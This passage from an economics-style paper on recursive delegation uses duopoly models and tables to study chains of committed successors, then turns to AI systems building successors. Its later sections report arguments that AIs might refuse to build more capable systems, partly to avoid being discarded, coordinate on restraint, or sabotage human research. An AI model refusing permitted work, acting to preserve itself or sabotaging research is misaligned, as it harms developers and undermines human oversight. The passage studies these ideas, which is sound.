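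Whether evolved behavior is efficient depends on the range of preferences a model allows. In the duopoly, the evolved firms earn 72 each, though they could earn 112.5 by making only 7.5 units each. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes how newcomers can invade an inefficient population by imitating its members when they meet them and cooperating with one another. In the duopoly, such newcomers would make 12 units against the existing firms, earning 72 as everyone else does, but 7.5 against each other, earning 112.5. An agent with only an imagined saving cannot treat the two groups differently.

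The same approach works when agents divide the pie. When a fifth of the population is locked in, everyone averages 48. A newcomer that splits evenly with its own kind and demands 60 from everyone else does better once it meets another like itself. So the best replacement for a locked successor may be a more discriminating agent rather than one that is softer towards everyone. The paper adds that the effort of learning and carrying out such a complex strategy may change which preferences survive.

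Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that some inefficient strict equilibria stop being stable when players have any chance, however small, of seeing their opponent's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this depends on how much players learn about those preferences. If they receive only an almost uninformative signal, all strict equilibria remain stable, no matter how often the signal arrives.

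### Evolution without re-delegation

No successor re-delegates in any of these models. In the evolutionary models, agents with an unsuitable objective become rarer, but they never choose other agents to replace them. The models can show which objective would do best against a given population, but not whether a successor could adopt that objective or would want to by its own standards.

Dufwenberg and Güth see it as an advantage that an evolutionary explanation doesn't require anyone to choose the institution or be the first to delegate. Explaining an institution by someone's strategic choice requires an earlier institution in which to make that choice, and this pushes the problem back with "no natural starting point".

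*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) combines evolution with a choice of delegate. Randomly paired people play a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each person picks either an AI that can only cooperate or one that leaves them free to defect, and the other person sees which. Some people are selfish, while others will cooperate if they expect the same in return.

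The restricted AI reassures willing cooperators but lets selfish people exploit its users. Whether it benefits its users therefore depends on how many counterparties are willing to cooperate, much as the demand for 60 depended on how many were flexible. Because selfish people earn more, they become more common, and demand for the restricted AI eventually falls to zero. Its users can abandon it because they choose an AI again for each encounter, but a successor with an irrevocable commitment would have to keep cooperating with people who defect.

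## When both sides keep delegating

When both owners appoint managers at the same time, each chooses one who imagines a saving of 6 per unit, and each firm earns 72 instead of 100. Evolution favours the same distortion in the duopoly. If the managers can appoint managers too, the contest moves one link down both chains and both firms earn even less. An owner who foresaw every later handover could still earn 112.5 when only one firm delegated, but foresight no longer protects the owners when both firms delegate.

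The main formal result comes from *Limit theorems for recursive delegation equilibria*, in which the economists Koray and Sertel study a symmetric duopoly like this one, where demand is a straight line, the firms set quantities and delegating costs nothing. They prove that each owner gains by lengthening her own chain. As the chains grow without limit, total output rises towards the socially efficient level, at which the price equals the cost of production, and the objective each owner gives her first manager approaches true profit. The last two findings seem to conflict, because two managers who maximised true profit would make 10 units each and keep the price well above cost.

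### How far each firm gives way

Suppose each side makes k handovers. The two owners appoint managers simultaneously, and everyone sees the managers' objectives. The managers then appoint sub-managers simultaneously, and so on down to the last appointees, who set output. Everyone foresees how the later steps will go.

An agent that picks a successor is really picking its firm's final output, since it can work out where each possible successor would lead. It also knows that the rival will end up making less if its own firm makes more. Let s be the number of units that the rival gives up for each unit the firm adds. One more unit then lowers the price by only 1 − s, because the rival's retreat makes up the rest. An agent with an imagined saving of t expands its firm's output, q, until the gain from selling one more unit equals the loss from a lower price on all of them:

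margin + t = (1 − s) × q.

The margin is 30 minus the output of both firms. If the rival makes r units, the condition becomes

q = (30 + t − r)/(2 − s).

This firm therefore gives up 1/(2 − s) units for each unit that the rival adds. That number is the slope of its reply curve, which relates its final output to the rival's once its own remaining handovers are counted. An agent one link higher on the rival's side has to reckon with this slope when it picks a successor. If s(k) is the slope for a firm whose current agent has k handovers ahead, then

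s(k) = 1/(2 − s(k − 1)).

An agent with no handovers left takes the rival's output as given, so for it s is zero. It gives up half a unit for each unit the rival adds, so s(0) = 1/2. The formula then gives 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 for one, two and three handovers left, and s(k) = (k + 1)/(k + 2) in general.

An owner with k handovers ahead faces a rival whose slope is s(k − 1), or k/(k + 1), and she imagines no saving. Her condition is therefore margin = q/(k + 1). Both firms make q units, so the margin is also 30 − 2q. Putting the two together gives

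q = 30(k + 1)/(2k + 3)

and a profit for each firm of

900(k + 1)/(2k + 3)².

| Handovers on each side | Units an owner expects the rival to give up per extra unit | Output of each firm | Margin | Profit of each firm | First manager's imagined saving | Imagined saving of the agent that sets output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 12 | 6 | 72 | 6 | 6 |
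| 2 | 2/3 | 12.9 | 4.3 | 55.1 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 44.4 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 13.6 | 2.7 | 37.2 | 0.7 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 14.3 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 0.1 | 13.0 |
| Limit | 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Each link makes both sides tougher because it steepens the agents' responses to each other's output. An agent that expects the rival to retreat can expand without lowering the price much. For the same reason, it adjusts its own output more when the rival's output changes, so it retreats further when the rival expands. The agent one link up on the other side sees that larger retreat and picks a tougher successor to bring it about. Because both sides do this at once, neither owner in the table gets the retreat it aims for, and both firms' outputs climb from 10 towards 15.

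An owner can't protect her profit by keeping her own chain short. If both sides have one handover and one owner adds a second, her profit rises from 72 to 75 and the rival's falls to 50. The rival's owner then does better by adding one too, which leaves each firm with 55.1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it recurs at every chain length. This kind of incentive explains the endless channels in *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists*, since at any finite length someone would want to add another link.

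In the limit, buyers gain 250, the same as when one firm's chain drove the price down to cost, while the two owners together lose 200. The first handover on each side removes most of the waste, raising the combined gains of buyers and firms from 400 without managers to 432, out of a possible 450.

Koray and Sertel suggest that a regulator could use this regress to come as close as it liked to an efficient and truthful outcome, through what they call a Pretend-but-Perform Mechanism. The mechanism lets a firm pretend to have an objective that is not its own, but the firm must then act as that objective requires. Repeating this step many times takes the place of a long chain of managers. A regulator who wants low prices would therefore encourage the regress, even though an owner would like to stop it.

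### Why the first manager is almost honest

The table also shows why the findings only appear to conflict. The first manager's objective approaches true profit, but the objective of the agent that sets output moves away from it. With three handovers on each side, the successive imagined savings are 1.1, 3.3 and 10, so most of the distortion comes at the last handover.

Agents near the top of a long chain face almost the same problem as their makers. An owner with ten handovers ahead expects the rival to cut output by 10/11 of a unit for each unit her firm adds. Her manager, with nine ahead, expects a cut of 9/10. They would choose nearly the same output if they shared an objective, so the owner needs to change the manager's objective only slightly. At the bottom, an agent with one handover left expects a cut of half a unit, while its successor takes the rival's output as given and so expects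 no cut. The successor would produce much less than its maker wants if it had the same objective, so the maker has to change the objective a lot.

When only one side delegates, a foreseen chain also leaves the distortion to the last handover, but it doesn't harm the owner. Here, with both sides delegating, a first manager with an imagined saving of 0.1 leads to an outcome that costs the owner more than four-fifths of her profit. An owner who assumed she was safer the more closely her first successor shared her objective would have it backwards.

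### The same regress without any managers

A firm can produce this regress alone by selling part of its output forward, which means agreeing today to deliver it later at a price fixed today. Allaz and Vila (1993), in *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency*, study two firms that can do this in several rounds before they produce. Both firms sell forward, which leaves them worse off and consumers better off than if no forward market existed. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the outcome approaches the competitive one, with price equal to cost.

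Suppose there is one round and each firm sells 6 units forward. When a firm later sets its output, a lower price no longer reduces what it earns on those 6 units, so it produces more than it otherwise would. If its rival makes 12 units, it makes half of 30 + 6 − 12, which is also 12. A manager who imagined a saving of 6 would choose the same output. Buyers foresee the final price and pay no more than that for forward units, so each firm's total profit is 72, as with one manager on each side.

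The match holds for any number of rounds. A firm that has already sold y units feels a fall in price only on the q − y units that it has still to sell. With further rounds to come, it counts on the rival giving up s units for each unit it adds, so it expands until

margin = (1 − s) × (q − y).

Solving for q gives

q = (30 − r + (1 − s)y)/(2 − s).

In the reply curve, forward sales replace the manager's imagined saving, but the rival's output is still divided by 2 − s. The curve's slope therefore follows the same rule from round to round, and N rounds of forward sales lead to the same output as N handovers. With three rounds, each firm sells 3.3 units forward in each round and the last 3.3 when it produces.

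A firm that has sold forward is in the same position as the successor, because its interest in the price has changed and it can change that interest again. Its contract with the buyer makes the sale irrevocable. A ban on appointing further agents would therefore not stop the regress if the agent could still sell forward, just as a veto over appointments did not stop a manager from signing a binding contract to deliver.

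*A general model of oligopoly endogenizing Cournot, Bertrand, Stackelberg, and Allaz-Vila* (Breitmoser, 2010) extends the result to any number of firms. For two firms, its formula gives a margin of 30/(2N + 3) after N rounds, the same as in the table. With three firms the decline is much faster. Each earns 56.3 without forward sales, then 27, 13.0 and 6.4 after one, two and three rounds, so each round roughly halves the profit. When a firm expands, two rivals now cut output instead of one, so the price is even less sensitive to the firm's own output.

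### Rivals that can no longer retreat

Breitmoser mainly asks what happens when firms can also build capacity in advance, and his answer weakens the case for a collapse. Once a rival has paid for its capacity, it saves nothing by leaving some of it idle, so it may keep its output unchanged when the other firm expands. If it does, expanding isn't worthwhile. But if a firm cuts its own capacity, its rival has a reason to build more. Neither firm then wants to expand or cut capacity, so many different outcomes are stable.

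With one planning period in the duopoly, two firms that behave alike can each earn anything from 72 to 100. Alternatively, one firm can lead, earning 112.5 while the other earns 56.3. Further planning periods add worse outcomes without removing the better ones. After ten periods, each firm may earn as little as 18.7, but 100 each is still possible. Breitmoser concludes that the firms' expectations of each other determine which outcome occurs, and that historical precedent or social norms may shape those expectations.

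A tougher successor gains nothing against a rival that has already paid for its capacity, just as it gained nothing in the one-sided chain once the rival had left the market. The fourth premise of the regress argument fails in both cases. The advantage of early investment for the owners is that it can take effect while they still have profits to protect.

The fall to zero also depends on the firms selling identical products. Ünver (1995), in *Delegation in a duopolistic differentiated goods market with Cournot competition*, studies chains of managers when the products differ and the firms set quantities. He too finds that the first objective approaches true profit and that total output rises with each added link, but output approaches "some output level", which need not be the efficient one.

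Suppose that each unit a firm sells still lowers its own price by 1, but each unit its rival sells lowers that price by only 0.9. The rival then has less effect on the price and less reason to respond, and the slope of the reply curve settles at about 0.63 instead of 1. Each firm's profit falls from 107 without managers to about 72 with endless chains. If the rival's effect is 0.99, the products are almost identical, but each firm still earns about 28. Breitmoser's comparable limit for forward sales gives the same numbers.

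The effect of endless forward sales also depends on the assumption of straight-line demand and constant costs. Breitmoser (2012), in *Allaz-Vila competition with non-linear costs or demands*, considers a family of curved demand functions and costs that rise with output. In both cases, endless forward sales move the firms only part of the way from the outcome without forward sales to the outcome of price competition. The regress still runs without end and lowers the firms' profits, but never to zero.

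### When firms set prices

Owners of firms that compete by setting prices want managers less aggressive than themselves, so they would choose managers who overestimate the cost of each unit. If both owners do this, both firms gain.

The effect of forward trading reverses in the same way. *Softening Competition through Forward Trading* (Mahenc and Salanié, 2002) shows that price-setting firms buy their own output forward instead of selling it. A firm that has agreed to buy units at a fixed price profits if the market price is higher, so it has a reason to keep the price up. Its rival sees this and charges more as well. In the model, prices are higher than they would be without forward trading, and the effect is larger when the products are closer substitutes.

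They point to the coffee market of the late 1970s, when traders from producing countries held 35% of the contracts to buy on the New York exchange. Shortly afterwards the Bogota Group, an alleged cartel, faced charges of fixing coffee prices. Producers were buying forward while prices were high, but the case is weak evidence for the model, in which prices rise without any agreement between the firms.

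Yıldırım's (1995) master's thesis, *Delegation in a duopolistic differentiated goods market with Bertrand competition*, supervised by Koray, examines two firms that compete in prices (Bertrand competition), each with a chain of up to five managers. Yıldırım finds that profits rise with every added link, so each firm has a reason to delegate again. He conjectures that in the limit the firms reach full collusion, setting the prices they would set if they acted as one, without ever cooperating.

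A simple market puts the conjecture to the test. Suppose that each firm sells

a − p + 0.5 × the rival's price

when its own price is p, that production costs nothing, and that managers may imagine a cost. Two firms that acted together would both charge a. Without managers, each charges half of a + 0.5 × the rival's price, so both charge 0.667a, and each raises its price by 0.25 for every 1 that the rival adds.

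The derivation then runs as before. Suppose an agent expects the rival to raise its price by v for each 1 that the agent's firm adds. The rival's increase brings back 0.5v of the customers lost for each 1 added. The agent's firm then responds to a change in the rival's price with a slope of 0.5/(2 − 0.5v). Starting from 0.25, the slope rises to 0.2667, then 0.2679, and hardly changes after that. When both firms charge the same price, an owner who expects v chooses a/(1.5 − 0.5v).

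| Handovers on each side | Price when firms set prices | Profit as a share of full collusion | Price when firms set quantities | Profit as a share of full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667a | 88.9% | 0.800a | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0.727a | 92.6% | 0.737a | 93.1% |
| 2 | 0.732a | 92.8% | 0.732a | 92.8% |
| Limit | 0.732a | 92.8% | 0.732a | 92.8% |

When firms set prices, profits rise with every link, as Yıldırım found, but the gains are tiny after the second link and the price levels off at 0.732a. Five links with rising profits are therefore poor evidence about where the chain ends. Full collusion would need a slope of 1, with each firm fully matching the other's price increases. The conjecture also fails for closer substitutes. If the coefficient on the rival's price in demand is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the price starts at 0.909a and rises along the chain to about 1.87a, compared with 5a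 under collusion.

Yıldırım states the conjecture in general terms, but this calculation refutes it only if managers differ from their owners solely in the costs they imagine. Managers who care about the rival's profit can do better for their owners. Suppose each owner can choose how much weight her manager gives to that profit. With one handover on each side, both owners choose a weight of one third and both firms charge 0.75a, which is already above the 0.732a ceiling for an endless chain of cost-misjudging managers. A manager who cares about the rival's profit responds more strongly to the rival's price, so appointing him changes the slope of the firm's response as well as its price.

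The right-hand half of the table shows the same market when the firms set quantities. The price starts higher than when they set prices, and each link in the chain lowers it. The two chains approach the same price from opposite sides, so the regress lowers profit for owners who set quantities and raises it for owners who set prices, though both end with the same profit.

They meet because an agent near the top of a long chain expects the rival to respond almost as strongly as its own firm would, since the two slopes are only one link apart. Economists call a firm's expectation about its rival's response a conjecture, and a conjecture is consistent if it matches how the rival would really respond. *Profitable strategic delegation with conjectural variations* (2018) finds that when conjectures must be consistent, a linear duopoly with differentiated products reaches the same outcome whether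 the firms compete in prices or in quantities. Long chains lead the firms to that outcome even if consistency isn't assumed at the start. With identical products, the outcome is a price equal to cost, which two price-setting firms reach without managers.

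## The cost of building each successor

In *Limit theorems for recursive delegation equilibria*, endless delegation is worthwhile because each handover is free. Real successors cost something, such as a manager's salary or the computing power needed to train an AI system. As the chains on both sides grow, an owner gains less from adding another handover, so even a small cost eventually exceeds the gain.

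### When another handover stops paying

Suppose both firms have chains of k handovers and one owner adds another at the top of hers. The rival's reply curve then has a slope of (k + 1)/(k + 2), as derived earlier. Since the rival's owner imagines no saving, her firm makes

r = (30 − q)(k + 1)/(k + 2)

when the first firm makes q. The margin is 30 − q − r, or (30 − q)/(k + 2), so the first owner earns q(30 − q)/(k + 2). This is highest at q = 15, where it equals 225/(k + 2). Without the extra handover she would have earned 900(k + 1)/(2k + 3)². The difference is her gain:

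225/((k + 2)(2k + 3)²).

| Handovers already made on each side | Profit of each firm | Gain from adding one alone | Gain from matching a rival that adds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12.5 | 15.75 |
| 1 | 72 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 1.15 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 44.4 | 0.56 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 37.2 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

If each successor costs 2 and the owners add one at a time as long as the next one is worth its cost, both stop at two successors. Each owner keeps 55.1 − 4 = 51.1, compared with 100 if neither had delegated. If a successor cost more than 12.5, neither owner would have made the first handover alone.

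Lowering the cost of each successor lengthens the chains slowly. In long chains the gain is roughly 56/k³, so the cost has to fall to about an eighth of its value for the chains to double in length. Even at a cost of 0.01, the chains stop at 17 handovers, by which point each owner keeps less than 12.

Any fixed cost therefore limits the chains, but it saves little of the owners' profit because the first few handovers cause most of the loss. The owners may even prefer a higher cost. If the cost of a successor rose from 2 to 4, each owner would stop after one handover and keep 68. Once both have delegated, each can keep at most about 69, which happens when a successor costs just over 3.

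Where the two owners stop also depends on what they expect of each other. At a cost of 2, a third handover is worth making only if the rival makes one too. If each owner expected the other to make a third handover, both would make one, and each would end up with 38.4.

An owner who foresaw the escalation might do better to appoint nobody. Against a chain of any length, a firm without managers makes 7.5 units and earns 56.25, which is more than 51.1. Making one handover against the rival's two brings in only 50 before costs. But the rival would earn over 100 if she appointed nobody, so each owner would want the other to hold back.

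All this assumes that the owners decide how long their chains will be. If the successors decide, they measure the gain by their own objectives. Suppose each firm has one manager who imagines a saving of 6. If only one of the managers appointed a sub-manager, the value of the outcome by his own objective would rise from 144 to 162, a gain of 18 compared with the owner's 12.5. The gains also rose along the chain when only one side delegated. A fixed cost low enough to allow the first handover would therefore not stop a successor from delegating if it expected its own appointee to do the job.

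### Firms that split into rival divisions

Economists have found a similar stopping rule for firms that split into competing divisions or franchises. Each division sets its own output and ignores the harm to the firm's other divisions, so a divided firm produces more and its rivals cut back. If one firm in the duopoly splits in two, the market has three sellers making 7.5 units each. The divided firm makes 15 units in total and earns 112.5, the same as its owner could have earned by appointing the best manager.

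A firm with m divisions whose rival has t earns 900m/(m + t + 1)², which is highest when m = t + 1. Each firm wants one more division than the other, so if divisions are free, no finite numbers of divisions satisfy both firms. According to Corchón and González-Maestre's *On the competitive effects of divisionalization* (2000), Corchón showed in 1991 that free divisions can lead to perfect competition even with few firms, and Polasky found a similar result in 1992. The 2000 paper extends the result to a wider range of demand curves, provided there are enough firms.

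In the duopoly, two firms with k + 1 divisions each earn the same as two firms with k handovers each, so the costs that stop further handovers also stop further divisions. *On the Social (Sub)Optimality of Divisionalization under Product Differentiation* (Lambertini and Pignataro, 2019) studies two firms that each decide whether to add a second division at a fixed cost. With identical products and the numbers used here, both firms split if the cost is below 12.5, and neither does if it is above 15.75. Between those figures, either outcome is stable. Both firms always earn more if neither splits than if both do.

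Lambertini and Pignataro also find that splitting may be unprofitable even when it is free. If a unit sold by one firm lowers the other's price by less than about 0.77 times as much as it lowers the firm's own price, neither firm wants to be the first to split, because a second division would expand output too far. Divisions come in whole numbers, so an owner can't make the kind of small adjustment she could make by slightly distorting a manager's objective.

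When each division has a cost, firms create a finite number of them. Baye, Crocker and Ju (1996), in *Divisionalization, Franchising, and Divestiture Incentives in Oligopoly*, find that firms still create divisions, which lowers their profits but benefits society overall. If demand and costs are linear, two firms choose the socially optimal number, while three or more choose too many.

In the duopoly, the cost of divisions stops the two firms from adding more at the point a regulator would want. If there are n divisions in total, one more adds about 900/(n + 1)³ to the combined gains of buyers and firms. When both firms have the same number of divisions, a firm's own gain from adding one is about the same. At a cost of 2 per division, both calculations stop at about 3.3 divisions per firm, ignoring the need for whole numbers. The owners would have preferred to stop much earlier.

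Costs can also keep firms out of the market. Corchón and González-Maestre model a market in which each firm pays an entry fee and can form only a limited number of divisions. As the fee falls to zero and the limit on divisions rises indefinitely, the market may approach perfect competition, or it may end up with only a few undivided firms. The second outcome occurs when potential entrants foresee that competition between divisions would leave too little profit to cover the fee. Corchón and González-Maestre suggest that their model might explain why fast-food companies divide so readily, but admit that its results may be too extreme.

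### What each AI successor would cost

A building cost limits the length of a chain of successors only if it recurs with each one. Training each AI successor from scratch would impose such a cost. An AI that could copy itself and change the copy's objective might spend far less on each successor. It would still have to change something, because an exact copy would respond to the rival just as its maker does and so bring no strategic gain.

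Proving to others that a successor is committed may cost more than building the successor. Leskelä considers a shared arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than the bargainers, that would examine them and vouch for their commitments. She expects it to be expensive, and the bargainers would fund it only if it enabled agreements worth more than its cost. But once built, it could also check later successors, so its construction cost would do little to limit a long chain. She also suggests that early AI systems may be bad at making credible commitments, and that their successors might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. Proving commitment would then cost less for later successors.

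She thinks threats would be harder to prove than offers of cooperation, because verification takes effort on both sides and the target of a threat has little reason to help. Similarly, the rival in the duopoly has no reason to share the cost of verifying the manager's contract, because his appointment lowers its profit. The owner would have to pay the whole cost, and the appointment is worth only 12.5 to her.

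### The risk of a successor with the wrong goals

The successor might also not want what its maker intended. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this risk would make capable AI systems reluctant to build improved versions of themselves. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in which an AI devoted to making paperclips may refrain from developing a more powerful AI, because it would have as much trouble controlling that AI as humans have controlling AIs. Salib relies on fewer assumptions than Gans, who assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it cannot solve the control problem.

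Salib explains why an AI could not avoid the risk by copying its own objective. If a paperclip-making AI earns reward only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same rule will compete with it for resources. Even if the two share a single reward, training can give them goals that only resemble the rewarded one. The first AI might have come to value bending metal into paperclips, while the second finds casting more efficient and comes to value that instead. In one experiment Salib cites, an AI trained where keys were scarce learned to collect keys and open chests with them. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

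Whether an AI hesitates depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor, which means giving it the intended goals. Salib expects recognising the danger to come first and alignment last, because most people can follow the argument about the danger, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, at least if the AIs get to decide, AI progress will pause at roughly human ability until someone solves alignment.

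Salib's argument concerns successors that are more capable than their makers, whereas a successor built as a commitment needs only a different objective. Small errors in that objective may be tolerable. In the duopoly, if the manager's imagined saving differs from the ideal 7.5 by e, the owner loses 2e²/9. She loses 2 if the error is 3, and an error of 7.5 in either direction cancels the whole gain from appointing him. But the handover is irrevocable, so she can't replace him if she gets it wrong. If he were also more capable than her, she might lose much more than the gain from delegating.

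### Would the risk make AI systems hesitate?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, expect less restraint. A page on the book's website, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, predicts that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that improvement is useful, but thinks the risk that an AI's goals will change outweighs the benefit until the AI can align its successor.

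Some readers of a shorter version of the paper replied that an AI could improve without putting a successor in charge. It could get faster processors, train narrow tools, or run temporary copies that cannot copy themselves. Salib agrees that some improvements carry less risk but expects them to bring smaller gains in ability. Faster processors and better tools matter less to the regress because they need not change the objective a rival responds to. A temporary copy with a different objective could serve as a delegate, but it would have one fewer way to hand over control again because it could not copy itself.

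The difficulty of alignment may also depend on how much more capable each successor is than its predecessor. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that each generation of AI would only have to align a slightly more capable one. Later generations would face a harder problem but could also put more work into it, so the cost need not rise along the chain. One critic objected that this assumes a trustworthy first generation, which people don't yet know how to build.

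Small errors could still add up. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses agents that can change themselves but do not optimise perfectly, and concludes that their alignment with the original goals can deteriorate exponentially. Incomplete knowledge alone does not have this effect. In a chain of successors, the first delegator may therefore have more to fear than any later one, because each successor may accept the difference between itself and the next, while the total departure from the first delegator's goals grows.

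*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* urges AI systems to refuse to build more capable ones, partly because developers would then discard the older systems. One reader described a role-playing exercise in which the AIs refused to improve themselves because they doubted they could control the result. This is evidence that the argument can persuade people in such games, but not that real AIs would act on it. Another reader pointed out that competition might override an AI's caution, because it might expect a competitor's AI to go ahead anyway.

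Salib suggests that AI development may have two stable outcomes, one where everyone builds more capable AI and one where nobody does. The duopoly also has two stable outcomes when a successor costs between 12.5 and 15.75, since each owner delegates only if she expects the other to. Salib thinks AIs might coordinate on restraint more easily than humans, because they could show one another their code or because there would be few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building the successors that the AIs had refused to build.

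For now, AI companies decide whether to build successors, and AI systems help build them. The news site Transformer, in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their leading models have contributed to their own development. This help doesn't show that an AI acting on its own goals would choose to build a successor. The essay on refusal concedes that a company could retrain a reluctant model until it complied. The model's fear of a misaligned successor would then not deter whoever makes the decision.

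## What counterparties can see and foresee

When the two owners lengthened their chains one handover at a time, each considered only whether the next handover would bring her a net gain, not how the other would respond. An owner who can see her rival's chain, and knows that her rival can see hers, may do better to plan the whole chain at once or never begin one.

### Fixing the length of a chain in advance

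Suppose each owner fixes her number of handovers in advance, both owners can see both numbers, and handovers are free. The last appointees on both sides set output at the same moment, so the longer chain of handovers starts earlier.

If the rival has m handovers and the owner has more, her firm makes 15 units and she earns 225/(m + 2), as when one owner added a single handover to chains of equal length. The rival makes 15(m + 1)/(m + 2) units at a margin of 15/(m + 2), and earns

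225(m + 1)/(m + 2)².

It doesn't matter how far ahead the owner is, because she can pass her own objective down through any extra links she foresees. The table shows the owner's profit for each combination of lengths.

| Owner's handovers | Rival makes 0 | Rival makes 1 | Rival makes 2 | Rival makes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 1 | 112.5 | 72 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 112.5 | 75 | 55.1 | 42.2 |
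| 3 | 112.5 | 75 | 56.25 | 44.4 |

If the rival has made one handover, the owner wants at least two. If the rival has made two, she does equally well with three or none. If the rival has made three or more, she does best by making none, which earns her 56.25, since even a fourth handover would earn her only 45.

If an owner's rival has a longer chain, the rival makes 15 units however the owner organises her own firm. Her best reply is 7.5 units, which is what she would make without a manager. One handover would raise her output to 10 units and two to 11.25, but the extra units would only lower the price.

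One owner can therefore set up a long chain of handovers while the other stands aside, and neither would want to change her decision alone. The owner with the long chain earns 112.5. She would earn the same from a single handover if her rival still stood aside, but the rival would then make two handovers and earn 75. The extra handovers protect her earnings by leaving the rival with no profitable way to compete.

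If each handover costs 2 and one owner decides first, two handovers are enough to deter the rival from making any. The rival keeps 56.25 by making none, compared with 51.1 if it makes two and 50.25 if it makes three. The first owner keeps 108.5. When the owners escalated step by step at the same cost, each kept 51.1.

Owners who have already begun to escalate cannot go back to zero, because their handovers are irrevocable, but they can still stop. If each side has one handover and one owner adds a single link, she earns 75, but her rival can then add two and leave her with 42.2. If she adds two links at once, she also earns 75, and her rival does best by adding none and earning 50.

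Each owner would still like to be the only one with a long chain. If both commit to three handovers before seeing the other's decision, each earns 44.4, less than either would have earned by not delegating.

A firm that produces second can still commit first. Without managers, a firm that visibly sets its output before its rival earns 112.5, and the rival earns 56.25. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011), the owners announce their managers' bonuses before either manager sets output. With two firms, only the owner whose manager produces second chooses to pay a bonus. With the duopoly's figures, she earns 75 and the firm that produces first earns 50, the same as with two handovers against one. That firm has to adapt to her tough manager because she makes the appointment before it sets its output.

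### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes a similar contest between agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat regardless of how it arose, and threatens anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating. Two such agents therefore race to commit first. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

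An agent commits "first" if it settles its own commitment before it learns about the other's, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. Kokotajlo argues that such agents would all benefit from learning more before anyone committed, but that each gains by committing early.

He considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code, and that it may care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many powerful agents.

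*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 reply, denies that there is much time pressure. It argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes before it simulates the other players and reads their commitments, unless it uses so much computing power that they can no longer simulate it. This helps only if each side can read the other, because an agent cannot influence others by reasoning well if its reasoning is hidden from them.

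### Refusing to reward a tough successor

Yudkowsky replies to Kokotajlo that a sensible counterparty would make such commitments unprofitable. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and one considers $5 each to be fair. If the other demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise, the first player accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less on average than the $5 the second player would get by asking for half.

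Under the same rule, with a pie of 100, a counterparty accepts a locked demand for 60 slightly less than five times in six, and a demand for 75 slightly less than two times in three. Either way, the successor averages just under the 50 its maker could have had by staying flexible. The first premise of the regress argument then fails, because the first handover doesn't benefit the maker. A successor that cares about its share also gains nothing by building another successor with a larger demand.

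However, refusing lowers the counterparty's own payoff. It gets 40 if it always accepts the demand for 60, but averages about 33.3 if it follows Yudkowsky's rule. When it meets a locked successor that nobody can call back, it would do better to accept, so following the rule requires the kind of commitment that the rule is meant to defeat.

The rule may still be worth adopting if it deters enough delegators. Suppose a counterparty announces it before delegators decide whether to lock in. The counterparty then gets 50 instead of 40 from each delegator the rule deters, and loses about 6.7 on each one that locks in anyway. It gains overall if the rule deters more than 40% of them. The rule can't deter delegators who have already handed over or who never learn of it.

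A comment on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay about this rule, makes a similar distinction for opponents that, like boulders, don't respond to incentives. An agent should swerve unless doing so brings more boulders towards it. A locked successor doesn't respond to incentives either, but somebody chose to create it. Whether to refuse it depends on whether its maker was counting on the counterparty to give way, which the counterparty may be unable to tell.

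A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about the same idea, raised another difficulty by asking why a player who gains power by publishing an acceptance rule should settle for half. The reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. That rule would backfire. A selfish proposer would do best to offer two-thirds of the pie, which the responder would accept four times in nine, so the responder would average only 29.6 out of 100. But a cruder rule, such as refusing anything below 90, would earn the responder 90 from a proposer who simply adapts to it.

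The arithmetic therefore doesn't explain why both sides should treat 50 as fair. If they disagree slightly, Yudkowsky's rule at least keeps the damage small. A player who sincerely believes 60 is fair will fail to reach a deal about one time in six, instead of every time. Yudkowsky presented the rule as an example of what a solution should look like, and said he could not derive it from first principles. Kokotajlo thinks agents worth calling rational will probably handle such cases well, but he isn't confident that the AIs people build will.

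Refusing to give way can cost less in the duopoly. Suppose the rival visibly commits to making 10 units whatever the owner does. The manager with an imagined saving of 7.5 then cuts back, and the rival earns 62.5, more than the 56.25 it would get by giving way. Against a machine that always makes 15 units, the same commitment earns the rival only 50, less than it would get by giving way. An owner who expects resistance therefore has a reason to prefer a fixed policy to an agent, and a fixed policy cannot delegate again.

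### Handovers that nobody else can see

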